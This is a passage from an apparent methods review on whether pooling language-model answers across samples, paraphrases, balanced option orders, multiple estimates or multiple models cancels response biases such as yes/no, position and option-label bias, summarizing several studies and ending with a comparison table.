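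Brucks and Toubia point out that an average of 50 percent doesn't show that the individual answers are good, since coin flips would average the same. They checked the quality of the answers in a further experiment with single words, using a rough measure of similarity based on how words occur together in text. By that measure, pooling made GPT-4 more accurate as well as less biased. When using every combination would be too much work, they recommend balancing "at minimum" the order and the labels.

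This condition is easy to miss. Columbia Business School's press release about the study, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), credits the result to averaging over "differently-worded prompts". It mentions further down that the researchers switched the order and labels, but someone who read only the headline might reword the question ten times and leave option A first in every version.

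### Other features of the prompt

Researchers who use language models to simulate voters face many more choices, including which model to use and how to describe each voter. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh treat these choices as part of the analysis. They tried 600 specifications on three items from the 2024 American National Election Studies survey, varying the model (six in all), persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of examples.

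The simulated parties differed in the expected direction in 95 percent of specifications for two items and 83 percent for the third. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16 percent of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5 percent. On the other two items, the choice of model mattered most.

Despite the agreement on direction, the gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as among real respondents on the items that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed. Averaging over prompts that all exaggerate the gap would give a precise estimate of an exaggerated gap. The study leaves open what happens to position and option-label bias, since the order and labels of the options are not among the features it lists.

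A model can also be asked for several estimates in one reply, which are then averaged. This takes only one call. Research on people makes this look promising, since averaging two guesses by the same person can improve accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that it helps less than averaging guesses by different people.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for either one estimate or five estimates with weights. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely it was that he drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. A GPT-6.1 model answered 2 percent when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent. The model wrote each number after seeing the previous ones, so there is little reason to expect their errors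 to be independent.

Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, covering effects such as anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and hindsight. Some measured the biases and others measured how the five-estimate format changed them. Eleven showed a reliable effect, and only one of these was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful. In that test, Jhang told the model that something had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100. Estimates that vary and cannot exceed 100 must average below it, which may partly explain the shift, but the same format moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer.

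A later experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same five numbers changed the error by only 0.05 points. Jhang did not test yes/no bias or option-label bias.

### Pooling over models

If one model's answers share an error, a different model might not have it. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models to forecast 31 events from a public tournament, with three attempts per question. They took the median forecast on each question and scored these medians by their average squared error, so lower is better. The models' median scored .20, compared with .15 for GPT-4 alone, .19 for the median of the human forecasters and .25 for always forecasting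 50 percent.

The individual forecasts averaged 57.35 percent, with a median of 60, but only 14 of the 31 events (45 percent) happened. The researchers suggest that the models may acquiesce, or tend to answer yes, and note that some models leaned further toward yes than others.

This is weak evidence of a bias towards Yes. Forecasts averaging 57 percent predict about 18 events. If the events were independent, chance alone could move the total by nearly three in either direction, so a total of 14 isn't very surprising. The models also gave probabilities instead of answering Yes, and nobody asked them about the opposite outcomes. Overestimating how much will change in three months would produce the same pattern.

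Later studies measured directly how much models share their errors:

- Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors on rough estimates of quantities correlated at .59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from thirty such models would then be worth about 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for thirty from one model.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of .77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. It gives .1 to .3 as typical for people.
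- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

Some correlation between forecasters is unavoidable because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Surprise can't explain the results on Colombian law, where the answers were already known.

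A panel still tends to beat its average member. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that votes among three models were more accurate than the average of 34 models, but did not consistently beat the best model in the panel. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6 percent lower than for teams of copies of one model. None of their 4,928 mixtures significantly beat the best single-model team.

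*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains that the most accurate models would make the best panel if their errors were independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model from another family can improve the panel more than a second model that makes the same mistakes, but adding models eventually stops helping.

### When biases point both ways

Whether pooling models removes a bias depends on its direction in each of them. Suppose the pulls in M models are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The pull left in their average has an expected square of

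μ² + τ²/M

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, all 15 models overestimated quantities on average, so the group's bias was as large as the average bias of its members. If their biases had been independent and in random directions, the group's bias would have been 3.87 times smaller.

Response biases look more promising because they often differ in sign, as they did in the study of 56 models. Huang's results for eight models without reasoning allow a direct calculation:

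| Pull | Average size in one model | Size after averaging the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Word, yes/no answers | .21 | .17 |
| Position, yes/no answers | .11 | .11 |
| Affirming or rejecting, letter answers | .14 | .14 |
| Letter, letter answers | .15 | .14 |
| Position, letter answers | .09 | .05 |

Only the last row shows much cancellation. Five of the eight models are from Anthropic, so a more varied panel might do better. But a researcher can't know this in advance without measuring each model's bias, and after doing that can correct each model individually. Pooling also changes the measurement from the stance of a single model to the average stance of eight, which may be useful for other purposes.

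### Kinds of pooling compared

The table below compares six ways of pooling answers. "Balanced polarity" means wording half the questions in the opposite direction. "Experiment" marks a result that a study in this field found or that follows from its published figures. "Algebra" marks a result that follows from the models of shared error or from the design of the prompt.

| | Yes/no bias | Position bias | Option-label bias | Mishandled negation | Social desirability |
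|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Stays (experiment) | Stays (experiment) | Stays (experiment) | Stays (algebra) | Stays (experiment) |
| Paraphrases of fixed form | Stays (experiment) | Stays (experiment) | Stays (algebra) | Stays if all share the negation (algebra) | Stays (experiment) |
| Balanced order and labels | Stays (experiment) | Cancels (experiment) | Cancels (experiment) | Stays (algebra) | Stays (algebra) |
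| Balanced polarity | Cancels (algebra) | Mostly cancels (experiment) | Mostly cancels (experiment) | Can get worse (algebra) | Mostly stays (experiment) |
| Free text | Cannot arise (algebra) | Untested | Cannot arise (algebra) | Untested | Untested |
| Several models | Shrinks slightly (experiment) | Shrinks by up to half (experiment) | Shrinks slightly (experiment) | Mostly stays (experiment) | Stays (experiment) |

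The pull cancels only if it is equally strong in both forms, the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, and, for balanced polarity, the two questions are exact opposites.

The entries for free text cover only the model's own answer, not how a second model judges it. Three of them are untested. A free-text answer doesn't involve choosing Yes or a lettered option, but the question may still describe one course of action before the other, or contain a "not" that the model overlooks. A model can also describe itself too favorably as easily in a paragraph as on a five-point scale. To test this, researchers could repeat the personality experiments with open questions and vary how obvious it is that the questions are a personality test.
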